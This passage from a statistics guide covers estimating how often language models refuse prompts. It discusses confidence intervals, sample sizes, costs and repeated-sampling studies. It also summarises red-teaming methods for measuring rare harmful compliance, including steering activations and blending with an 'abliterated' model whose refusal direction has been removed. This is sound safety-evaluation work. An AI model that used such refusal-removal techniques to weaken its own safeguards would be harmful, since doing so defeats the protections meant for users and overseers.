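When the true refusal rate p is small, the relative standard error of an estimate from n samples is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of refusals. Relative precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many refusals the tester collects. A relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 refusals, which means about 2,500 samples at a true rate of 1% and 25,000 at 0.1%. If 25 of 2,500 samples are refusals, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.7% to 1.5%.

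Two of McGrath and Burke's examples show how little the total number of observations affects relative precision. In a COVID-19 vaccine trial, 8 of 21,720 vaccinated people caught the disease after their second dose, so the 95% margin on that rate is 69% of the rate itself. Commercial jets had 23 accidents in 21.6 million departures in 2021, which gives a margin of about 40%. A result of 25 refusals in 2,500 samples has about the same relative precision, although there were thousands of times more departures than samples.

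| 95% margin, as a share of the rate | Samples at a true rate of 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 140 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| ±40% | 220 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| ±20% | 860 | 9,500 | 96,000 |
| ±10% | 3,500 | 38,000 | 380,000 |

These are McGrath and Burke's rounded figures for the Wald interval. For a margin of ±40% of the rate, the Wilson interval needs about the same number of samples and the Clopper–Pearson interval about 40% more. McGrath and Burke suggest margins between 10% and 50% of the rate and treat anything above 100% as unacceptable. A result of 3 refusals in 20 samples is just over that limit, because the Wilson half-width is 15.4 percentage points and the observed rate is 15%.

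They also found that the choice of formula matters much less once the relative margin is 50% or smaller, because the sample is then large enough for all four intervals they compared to perform similarly. The Wilson interval still needed the fewest samples to stay reliable. Choosing a sample size is difficult in practice because the tester has to guess the refusal rate before sampling. A tester who guesses 1% when the true rate is 0.1% will take 2,500 samples and see only two or three refusals.

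### Seeing a refusal at all

Sometimes a tester only wants to know whether a model ever refuses a prompt. Solving the equation behind the rule of three, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, for n gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one refusal:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| True refusal rate | Chance of at least one refusal in 20 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
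| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a column on quality control, gives a rule for mental arithmetic. If 1/p trials produce no failures, the tester has 63% confidence that the failure rate is below p. This confidence rises to 86% with 2/p failure-free trials and 95% with 3/p.

Small samples can make a rare behaviour look absent. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools failed at random, at rates as low as 0.01%. At the three lowest rates, 90 runs of up to 50 trials contained no failures. At a rate of 0.1%, a run of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures, so the result was close to what chance alone would produce. The paper calls this an "empty-tail artifact" and recommends checking the event counts behind any curve that seems to fall to zero.

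The same arithmetic can matter a great deal in safety testing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one greedy response per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe on greedy responses, but not after thousands of samples.

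### Showing that the rate is below 1%

A tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that a refusal rate is below 1% needs 299 samples with no refusals. With 300, the exact one-sided upper bound is 0.99%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 1.2%, and getting it below 1% takes 368 samples with no refusals.

A single refusal is enough to break the claim. One refusal in 300 samples raises the one-sided bound from 0.99% to 1.57%. To keep the bound below 1%, the tester would have needed a larger sample from the beginning:

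| Refusals observed | Samples needed for a bound below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The plan with the smallest sample is also the most likely to fail when the true refusal rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 0.1%, a plan that draws 300 samples and allows no refusals has a 74% chance of success, while one that draws 473 and allows one refusal has a 92% chance. If the true rate is 0.5%, which is still below the limit, the chances fall to 22% and 32%. A tester who expects the rate to be near the limit therefore needs many more samples.

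The table applies to sample sizes chosen in advance. If you draw 300 samples, see one refusal and then add 173 more, the error rate is different and depends on the stopping rule.

### Deciding against a threshold

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model refuses a prompt more than half the time, and will say yes only if the whole 95% interval lies above 50%. The sample should be large enough that this happens with, say, 80% probability when the true rate really is higher. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an online handbook from the US standards institute, derives sample sizes for such tests from the normal approximation. With a threshold p₀ and a true rate p₁, the standard formula is

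n = [ 1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 0.84 comes from the 80% probability of reaching a decision.

| True refusal rate | Distance from 50% | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | 5 points | 783 |
| 60% or 40% | 10 points | 194 |
| 70% or 30% | 20 points | 47 |
| 80% or 20% | 30 points | 20 |

Halving the distance between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the sample size needed, because the formula divides by the square of that distance. Near a threshold of 50%, n is about 2 divided by the squared distance. If the true rate equals the threshold, no sample size is large enough to tell them apart. It is sensible to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, for example by treating any rate from 45% to 55% as an even split.

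The formula becomes unreliable for very small samples. For a true rate of 90% it gives 10 samples, which just meets NIST's rule of thumb that n·p₀ and n(1 − p₀) should both be at least 5. But with 10 samples, the Wilson interval lies above 50% only after 9 or 10 refusals, which has a 74% chance of happening. With 12 samples, the interval has an 89% chance of lying above 50%.

The number of samples needed depends as much on the threshold as on the true refusal rate. If a prompt's true rate is 15%, about 14 samples are enough to show that the rate is below 50%, but showing that it is above 10% takes about 316. Larsen's recommended minimum of 3 samples per prompt concerns agreement with the majority label, so it is of little help in judging how well those samples measure the rate.

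### What the samples cost

The cost of these samples depends on the length of the responses and the price per token. This example uses assumed figures, not any company's actual prices. The prompt has 300 tokens and the average response has 500. The model under test costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A cheaper model acts as judge, reading 1,200 tokens and writing 20 for each response, at $1 and $5 per million.

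Each response then costs $0.0084 to generate and $0.0013 to label, or slightly less than one cent in total.

| Purpose | Samples per prompt | Cost for one prompt | Cost for 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 points | 20 | $0.19 | $58 |
| Within 10 points | 93 | $0.90 | $271 |
| Bound below 1%, if there are no refusals | 300 | $2.91 | $873 |
| Within 5 points | 381 | $3.70 | $1,109 |
| 20% relative standard error at a 1% rate | 2,500 | $24.25 | $7,275 |
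| The same at a 0.1% rate | 25,000 | $242.50 | $72,750 |

Under these assumptions, even thousands of samples are cheap for one prompt, but getting the same precision on every prompt in a large set is expensive. For $100, a tester can draw about 10,300 samples, enough to estimate the refusal rate to within 1 percentage point on one prompt or to within about 10 points on each of 100 prompts.

If the model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each response, and the provider charged for them as output, each sample would cost almost nine times as much. Human labelling would also raise the cost considerably, because 2,500 labels at 30 seconds each take about 21 hours.

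### When direct sampling costs too much

At rates of 1 in 100,000 or lower, estimating the rate by counting refusals is impractical for most testers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, make the same point about very low error rates on benchmarks. The alternatives all need more access to the model than its text responses give.

One shortcut is to read the probability of a refusal from the model's token probabilities, which requires no repeated sampling. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able". The list includes "No,", which could also begin a good answer to a yes-or-no question, and it misses refusals worded differently. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability of "I can't" in a small Llama model. That phrase began about 88% of the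 refusals in its data. The probability was higher for a refused prompt than for an answered one about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This shortcut may help to find prompts worth sampling, but it is too rough to replace an estimate of p.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an older technique for rare events. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sample from this altered model. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely it was under the original model:

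estimate = (1/k) · Σ [ P_original(response) / P_altered(response) ]

Here k is the total number of samples, and the sum covers only the harmful responses. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, it counts as one thousandth of a harmful response. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method works poorly if the altered model rarely writes the kinds of harmful responses that the original would give.

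Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use extrapolation instead. (A rollout is one sampled response.) They wanted to know how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests that it almost always refuses. They paired it with an "abliterated" version, from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusing. At every token, they blend the scores from the two models:

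blended score = α · original score + (1 − α) · abliterated score

At α = 1 this is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the abliterated one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Starting at α = 0.95, lower α in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 responses at each step, until the model complies at least half the time.
2. Move back towards α = 1, drawing between 13 and 100 responses at each step, until none of them comply.
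3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose the compliance rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7. The line falls by a factor of ten for every 0.1, so it predicts a rate of 1 in 100,000 at α = 1. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the slope. If the line were 10% less steep, the predicted rate would be 2.5 times higher.

The figure of 30 times fewer rollouts describes a narrower result than the title suggests. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the model never complied with in 100 samples, and tested how well each method could identify the ones it complied with at least once in 100,000. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. This test measures how well a method separates two groups of prompts, which it can do even if its estimated rates are all too high or too low.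 Extrapolation also outperformed importance sampling, but they sampled from the abliterated model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the altered model close to the original.

The straight line is an empirical pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere. Blending changes the odds between any two tokens in a regular way, but the compliance rate is a sum over a huge number of possible responses, which need not follow a line. In a counterexample from a reader of their post, the original model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe model says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. The line would track only "numbskull", so it would predict a total insult rate about 11 times too low.

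Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the accuracy of the estimated rates more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then estimated how often it made specific security mistakes. For 32 targets, each a mistake by a particular version of the model, a line fitted to four blends missed the directly counted rate by a median factor of 2.11. Their own method, which estimates both the rate and the slope from a single blend, missed by a factor of 1.35 with the same number of labelled responses. In a wider set of 41 targets, 37 of its estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. The method mainly reduces the number of labels needed, since in the tests on short pieces of code it labelled about 1,000 responses per case but generated about 3,600.

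Neither team tested refusals, and there appears to be no published test of extrapolation on rare refusals. Pernice and Aranguri say their method can apply to any pass-or-fail property of a response, but it needs a second model in which that property is common. For rare refusals, the second model would be one that refuses often, perhaps a version trained or steered to be overcautious. This may work because refusals often use a few stock openings, and importance sampling was most accurate in Reichherzer and colleagues' tests when the failures took a single form. But an overcautious model might refuse at once with a stock phrase, while the original model's rare refusals come halfway through an answer. The extrapolated rate could then be far too low, so a tester should check the method against direct counts on a few prompts before relying on it.

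## Simulation tests of the intervals

Sample-size plans assume that a 95% interval contains the true refusal rate about 95% of the time. Researchers check this by choosing a true rate, simulating data from it and counting how often the interval contains that rate. Two recent simulation studies of language model evaluations favour the Wilson interval over the Wald interval for small samples. Neither study looked closely at true rates near 1%, where exact calculations give more mixed results.

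### How a coverage test works

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a true refusal rate p and a sample size n.
2. Generate n random labels on a computer, each a refusal with probability p, and calculate the interval.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Count the share of intervals that contain p.

With 2,000 repetitions and a coverage of 95%, the result has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

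For a single prompt, one can also calculate coverage exactly, because 20 samples can produce only 21 different refusal counts. Coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain the true refusal rate, p. Suppose p is 5%. The Wilson intervals for 0, 1 and 2 refusals contain 5%, but the interval for 3 refusals starts at 5.2%, just above the true rate, and the intervals for higher counts start higher. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 refusals are 35.8%, 37.7% and 18.9%, so coverage is 92.5%.

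### Coverage averaged over all true rates

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), or 80,000 in total. They were interested in accuracy on benchmark questions, but the calculation is the same for refusals if the samples are independent and have the same refusal probability p.

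The Wald and bootstrap intervals both had coverage well below their stated level. Even with 100 samples, the 95% Wald interval had a coverage of only 92.5%. Bowyer and colleagues computed each bootstrap interval by drawing 10,000 new datasets at random from the observed labels, with replacement, and taking the middle 95% of their rates. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the stated level at every sample size, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

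At 100 samples, about 2 of the 2.5 points of the Wald interval's shortfall come from datasets in which every label is the same. When p is uniform, all counts from 0 to n are equally likely, so these datasets make up 2/(n + 1) of the total, which is half at n = 3, 18% at n = 10 and 2% at n = 100. The Wald interval shrinks to a single point on these datasets. The bootstrap interval does too, because resampling a dataset of, for example, 20 compliances can only produce compliances.

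The Bayesian interval's good result was guaranteed, because when the true rates come from the same distribution as the prior, 95% credible intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested true rates that did not match the prior. Some clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and others were fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. With the clustered rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this improved quickly with more data.

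These simulations provide little evidence about rare refusals. The most extreme fixed rate tested was 95%, which by symmetry also covers 5%. In the main experiment, only about 1 true rate in 100 would fall below 1%, so an interval method could miss the true rate every time in that range and lose only about one percentage point of average coverage.

### Coverage near zero

With 20 samples, one refusal gives a Wilson interval from 0.89% to 23.6%. Suppose the true rate is 0.88%. The interval for zero refusals contains it, but the interval for one refusal starts slightly too high, as do all the others. Coverage is therefore the chance of seeing no refusals at all:

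(1 − 0.0088)²⁰ = 83.8%

If the true rate is 0.89% instead, the interval for one refusal contains it, and coverage jumps to 98.6%.

| True refusal rate | Wald | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% |
| 0.88% | 16.2% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 98.3% | 81.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
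| 2% | 33.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 63.9% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 15% | 81.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |

(Exact coverage of 95% intervals from 20 samples.)

The Wald interval is very unreliable when refusals are rare. It always misses p when the sample contains no refusals, so its coverage can't exceed the probability of seeing at least one. The same limit applies to the bootstrap.

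Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson and Bayesian intervals equally, but their coverage differs when the true refusal rate is near zero. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian interval for 1 refusal in 20 samples starts at 1.17%. For true rates just below that, Bayesian coverage drops to 79%, which is lower than the Wilson interval's minimum coverage.

The uniform prior also produces intervals that leave out the rates closest to zero. After 0 refusals in 20 samples, the middle 95% of the posterior is 0.12% to 16.1%. If p is 0.1%, no possible count gives an interval that contains it, so coverage is exactly 0%. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) notes that Bayesian intervals can have zero coverage in this way. Bowyer and colleagues' published code returns this middle 95%. A tester who uses it should set the lower end to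 0 when there are no refusals, as Brown and colleagues do for the Jeffreys interval.

These failures occur in narrow ranges of p. Averaged evenly over true rates from 0 to 5%, coverage with 20 samples is 37% for Wald, 91% for the uniform prior, 95% for Wilson, 97% for Jeffreys and 99% for Clopper–Pearson. Wilson's interval is therefore reasonable on average for rare refusals, although a tester can't know whether a particular prompt's true rate falls in one of the ranges where it fails.

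The direction of the misses also matters. When the true rate is near 0.88%, all of the Wilson interval's misses come from a lower end that is too high, so the tester overstates how often the model refuses. The unmodified Jeffreys interval has an upper end of 11.7% after 0 refusals in 20. If the true rate is just above that, coverage is about 89%, and most of the misses understate the refusal rate.

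### Why coverage jumps up and down

Brown and colleagues calculated the coverage of the Wald interval for many combinations of p and n, and found that coverage can change sharply between them. With 100 samples, it is 95.2% if p is 10.6% and 91.1% if p is 10.7%. A larger sample can also lower coverage. If p is 50%, coverage falls from 95.1% with 17 samples to 91.9% with 40.

In the most striking example, the true rate is 0.5%. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 samples, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It falls because the upper end of the interval for exactly one refusal moves from just above 0.5% to just below it. The probability of exactly one refusal is 15%, so coverage drops by about 15 points.

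The Wilson interval's coverage can jump in the same way. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) simulated coverage for every sample size from 1 to 100 and every true rate from 1% to 99%, in one-point steps. Exact calculation gives the Wilson interval 84.3% coverage with 17 samples and 98.6% with 18 when the true rate is 1%. With more than 17 samples, its coverage is lowest at a true rate below 1%, which the paper's 9,900 combinations don't include.

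Coverage jumps as p changes under every ordinary method, because refusals come in whole numbers. A small change in p can move it past the end of the interval for one count, which removes that count's probability from the coverage. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) calls the result a saw-tooth pattern and notes that it arises with any method of forming these intervals.

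Larger samples move Wilson's deepest dip in coverage to a refusal rate closer to zero but do not remove it. Brown and colleagues show that in large samples, coverage is 83.8% when the refusal rate p is 0.1765/n, or about 0.18% for 100 samples and 0.018% for 1,000. The expected number of refusals in the whole sample, np, is then only 0.18. If np is at least 1, Wilson's lowest coverage in large samples is 92%, compared with 86% for Wald. If np is at least 5, the figures are 93.6% and 87.0%.

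Those figures also undermine a common textbook rule that allows the Wald interval when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5. A tester can't check those conditions without knowing p.

For fewer than 50 samples, Brown and colleagues correct Wilson's interval by replacing its lower end with 0.051/n after one refusal and 0.355/n after two. With 20 samples, this moves the lower end from 0.89% to 0.26% for one refusal and from 2.8% to 1.8% for two. Coverage with 20 samples then no longer falls below 95% for true rates up to 2%.

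### When Clopper–Pearson is the better choice

The case for Wilson's interval depends partly on whether coverage should be 95% on average over p or at least 95% at every p. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* discusses an argument for using the average, which is that coverage is usually worst when p is near 0 or 1, and few people may be interested in those values. That argument is much weaker for rare refusals, because the tester is interested in values of p near 0.

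The same paper finds that coverage can stay low even in fairly large samples. With 250 samples and true rates from 1% to 99%, the lowest coverage was about 93% for the Wilson interval and 88% for the Jeffreys interval. The Jeffreys interval has low coverage at a true rate of 1%. After 250 samples with no refusals, its upper end is just under 1%, so a tester might report that the refusal rate is below 1%. But if the rate were exactly 1%, 250 samples would still contain no refusals 8% of the time.

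The price of the Clopper–Pearson guarantee is extra width, which on average is about 1/n, or 1 percentage point for 100 samples. Getting an interval 5 points wide takes about 40 more samples than with Jeffreys, for almost any true rate. The extra width is smaller when refusals are rare:

| Refusals in 20 | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
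| 2 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |

Clopper–Pearson is therefore the better choice when somebody will treat the limit as a guarantee, for example in a decision to release a model. It is also better when the sample contains only a few refusals or only a few compliances. For counts in between, the Wilson interval is shorter and its coverage is close enough to 95% for most purposes.

A tester with 20 samples could use the Wilson interval by default and switch to Clopper–Pearson for counts of 0, 1 or 2. This switch can only raise coverage, because the Clopper–Pearson interval contains the whole Wilson interval at each of those counts. In other cases, choosing a method after seeing the data is usually risky, as the example of the one-sided bound showed.

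Some methods are designed to give shorter intervals while keeping good coverage near zero. Brown and colleagues point to other exact intervals that are shorter than Clopper–Pearson. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* objects that these have odd properties, such as that the 90% interval from the shortest method does not always fit inside the 95% interval. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) shortens the Clopper–Pearson interval until its average coverage under a chosen prior is 95%. If p really is near 0 or 1, the adjusted interval is shorter than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals and has better coverage, but coverage may be poor if the prior is wrong.

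### The evalstats simulations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduced evalstats, a free Python package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. Arawjo based the choices on simulations with fewer than about 100 observations. For yes-or-no data, the simulations used 12 fixed true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. Seven of the 12 rates were within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the weak methods performed worse than they would have with uniformly distributed rates.

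Arawjo also compared the methods by interval score, where lower is better. The score is the interval's width, plus a penalty if the interval misses the true rate. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true rate and the nearer end of the interval.

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage at n = 15 | Lowest coverage in any combination | Average width | Interval score |
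|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18.2 points | 0.441 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 0.436 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 0.244 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 0.239 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 0.248 |

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. Jeffreys scored slightly better, but Arawjo preferred a non-Bayesian method for consistency with the rest of the package. The top three methods' scores are so close that the choice between them depends mainly on how much a tester cares about the worst case.

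Wilson's lowest coverage in the simulations was 90.8%, but the simulations did not include the true rates where its coverage is lowest. With 10 samples, its coverage is lowest at a true rate just below 1.8%, and with more samples that rate is lower still. The smallest true rate simulated was 2%. Another Bayesian interval, apparently the one with a uniform prior, had a lowest coverage of 81.0%, close to the exact figure of 81.7% for that prior with 10 samples and a true rate of 2%. Wilson's advantage over it in the worst case is therefore partly due to Arawjo's choice of true rates.

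Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 observations. Several refinements did not fix the bootstrap's low coverage in small samples of yes-or-no data. The studentized bootstrap, which rescales each resampled rate by its own standard error, did worse than the plain version, with 59.8% coverage at n = 15. A smoothed version reached 94.2% at n = 100 but only 72.2% at n = 15. The bootstrap also adds little here, since the binomial model already gives the probability of every count. For 3 refusals in 20, the bootstrap interval is 0% to 30%, almost the same as Wald's.

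The bootstrap did less badly on real data. Arawjo drew small random samples from large sets of benchmark results and treated the average of the full set as the true rate. With 15 observations, coverage was 85.5% for the bootstrap and 96.1% for Wilson. With 100, it was 95.3% and 96.2%. The bootstrap's failure at larger sample sizes thus depends heavily on how many true rates are near 0 or 1, and such rates are common for refusals of a single prompt.

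The two studies agree that Wald and bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples and that the Wilson interval is a good default. They differ more on Bayesian methods, which Bowyer and colleagues favour because they extend easily to harder problems, such as comparing two models on the same questions. For such comparisons with yes-or-no data, Arawjo found that an adjusted Wald interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and was much faster to calculate.

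Bowyer and colleagues tested samples as small as 3, whereas evalstats reports no statistics below 15 observations. Arawjo describes this limit as a necessary cutoff, loosely informed by the simulations. The stated reasons concern significance tests and corrections for errors by AI judges, not the Wilson interval, which had good coverage at n = 15. A tester with 10 samples can still calculate a Wilson interval without evalstats, but it will be wide.

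## Experiments that send models the same prompt repeatedly

Experiments on real models show which refusal rates occur in practice, whereas simulations have to assume a rate. In the studies below, models gave the same kind of response to most prompts nearly every time, but a minority of prompts got a real mixture of refusals and answers.

### How often the label changes

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), which gave 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The 20 responses received more than one label for 18% of requests to Gemma 3 12B, and for 26% to 28% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

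Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the responses for those figures. When Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses from Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of prompts got the same label all 20 times, compared with 73% when Claude did.

Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. With three labels, the label changed on 24.9% of prompts, averaged over the four models. With two labels, the average falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and 11.4% if they count as refusals.

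Consistency varied widely by topic. On 89% of requests for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared the majority label. The same was true of 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while the model is uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

All these percentages depend on the number of samples, because a small batch often misses the less common label. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, 20 samples will all be refusals about one time in eight, and four samples will all be refusals about two times in three.

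| Samples | True rate 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 41% | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 37% |

(Chance that every sample gets the same label, with two possible labels. The figures for true rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1% mirror those for 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%.)

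Current commercial models also give mixed responses to some prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* sent 7,664 benchmark prompts once to each of six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at the providers' default settings. It then sent each refused prompt, except the harmful requests, four more times to the model that had refused it. Two judge models labelled each response, and the paper counted only prompts where they agreed on at least three of the four new responses. These responses included both refusals and non-refusals on 1.9% of the counted prompts for GPT-5.6 sol, 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% to 11% for the other four models.

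These shares are very uncertain, because the judges disagreed most on borderline responses. Depending on how the disputed responses count, the figure for GPT-5.6 sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%. If every disputed response counts as a non-refusal, each of the six models has mixed results on 22% to 35% of prompts. The paper treats its figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and advises against using them to rank models.

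The repeated requests cover only refusals that the model itself wrote. In the first round, the provider's filter blocked 794 prompts for Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. The study recorded the filter's blocks separately, so its results don't show how consistently the filter blocks the same prompt.

In the same study, models complied with the mixed-response prompts 42.3% of the time in the responses used to select them, but only 23.1% of the time in a later run. Some drop is likely even if the models don't change, because a prompt that a model nearly always refuses can enter the mixed group through one chance compliance in four responses, which inflates its estimated compliance rate. A tester who selects prompts based on a small first batch of responses should estimate their refusal rates from new samples.

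### Agreement with the majority label

Larsen also studied how many samples a test needs, using the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and the labels from Llama 3.1 70B. For each prompt, Larsen drew some of the 20 responses at random, found their most common label and checked whether it matched the most common label of all 20. Larsen also did this separately for the five responses at each temperature.

| Samples drawn | From all 20 | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
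|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test combines several temperatures. These numbers are for finding the majority label, which is much easier than estimating the refusal rate p. Three refusals in three samples are good evidence that the model usually refuses, but the 95% Wilson interval for p runs from 44% to 100%. Even ten refusals in ten samples give an interval of 72% to 100%. The majority label is the same at refusal rates of 90% and 99%, but the model complies ten times as often at 90%, which matters a great deal if the request is dangerous.

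The average agreement is also higher than the agreement on difficult prompts. On the 68% of prompts where all 20 labels matched, any subset automatically agrees with the full set. The rest of the agreement must come from the other 32%, where one sample matched the majority about 77% of the time, three samples about 85% and ten about 93%.

The figures of 100% are true by construction, because the subset is then the full set. They don't show that 5 or 20 samples always give the right majority. If a model refuses a prompt 60% of the time and otherwise complies, five samples will contain a majority of compliances 32% of the time. Twenty samples will fail to contain a majority of refusals 24% of the time, counting ties as failures. Comparing subsets with a fresh set of responses would avoid inflating agreement by comparing responses with themselves.

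### Do estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples?

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts than Larsen and sampled each one up to 100 times. The test set had about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. The main result was the failure rate, which is roughly the share of responses that were harmful, incoherent or not a clear refusal of a harmful request.

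Broadwater reports that estimates stabilise after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, with diminishing returns beyond that. A companion paper on the same method, Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, repeats the claim. (It gives the number of prompts as about 225, although five prompts in each of 18 categories make 90.)

The binomial model allows a direct check of what 20 to 50 samples can show about one prompt:

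| Samples | 95% interval at an observed rate of 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 29.9% to 70.1% |
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 36.6% to 63.4% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 40.4% to 59.6% |

With 50 samples, an observed refusal rate of 10% is still compatible with true rates that differ by a factor of almost five. The benefit of each extra sample shrinks gradually, with no sudden drop between 20 and 50 samples.

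One likely reason the estimates looked stable sooner is that Broadwater's graph of failure rate against sample size shows an average over many prompts. If 90 prompts each had a failure rate of 10%, 20 samples per prompt would give a standard error of 6.7 percentage points for any one prompt but only 0.7 points for the average.

The graph also shows a running estimate, in which each point reuses all the earlier responses. After 50 samples, one more response can move the observed rate by at most 2 percentage points, but the standard error at a rate of 50% is still 7 points. The line can therefore look flat while it is far from the true value, and a rule that stops sampling when the line flattens would stop too early for many purposes.

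The companion paper also says that estimated failure rates rise from near zero with more samples, and that testing with few samples therefore underestimates the risk. For a fixed prompt and setup, the expected observed rate is the true rate, p, at every sample size, including one. Only the chance of seeing at least one failure rises with more samples. A test with few samples can therefore miss that a prompt ever fails, but the average failure rate over many prompts will not be systematically too low.

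### How the definition of failure changes the rate

Broadwater's judge gave each response one of several labels, which makes it possible to compare definitions of failure on the same data. At temperature 0, with 9,000 responses per model, Broadwater reports these rates:

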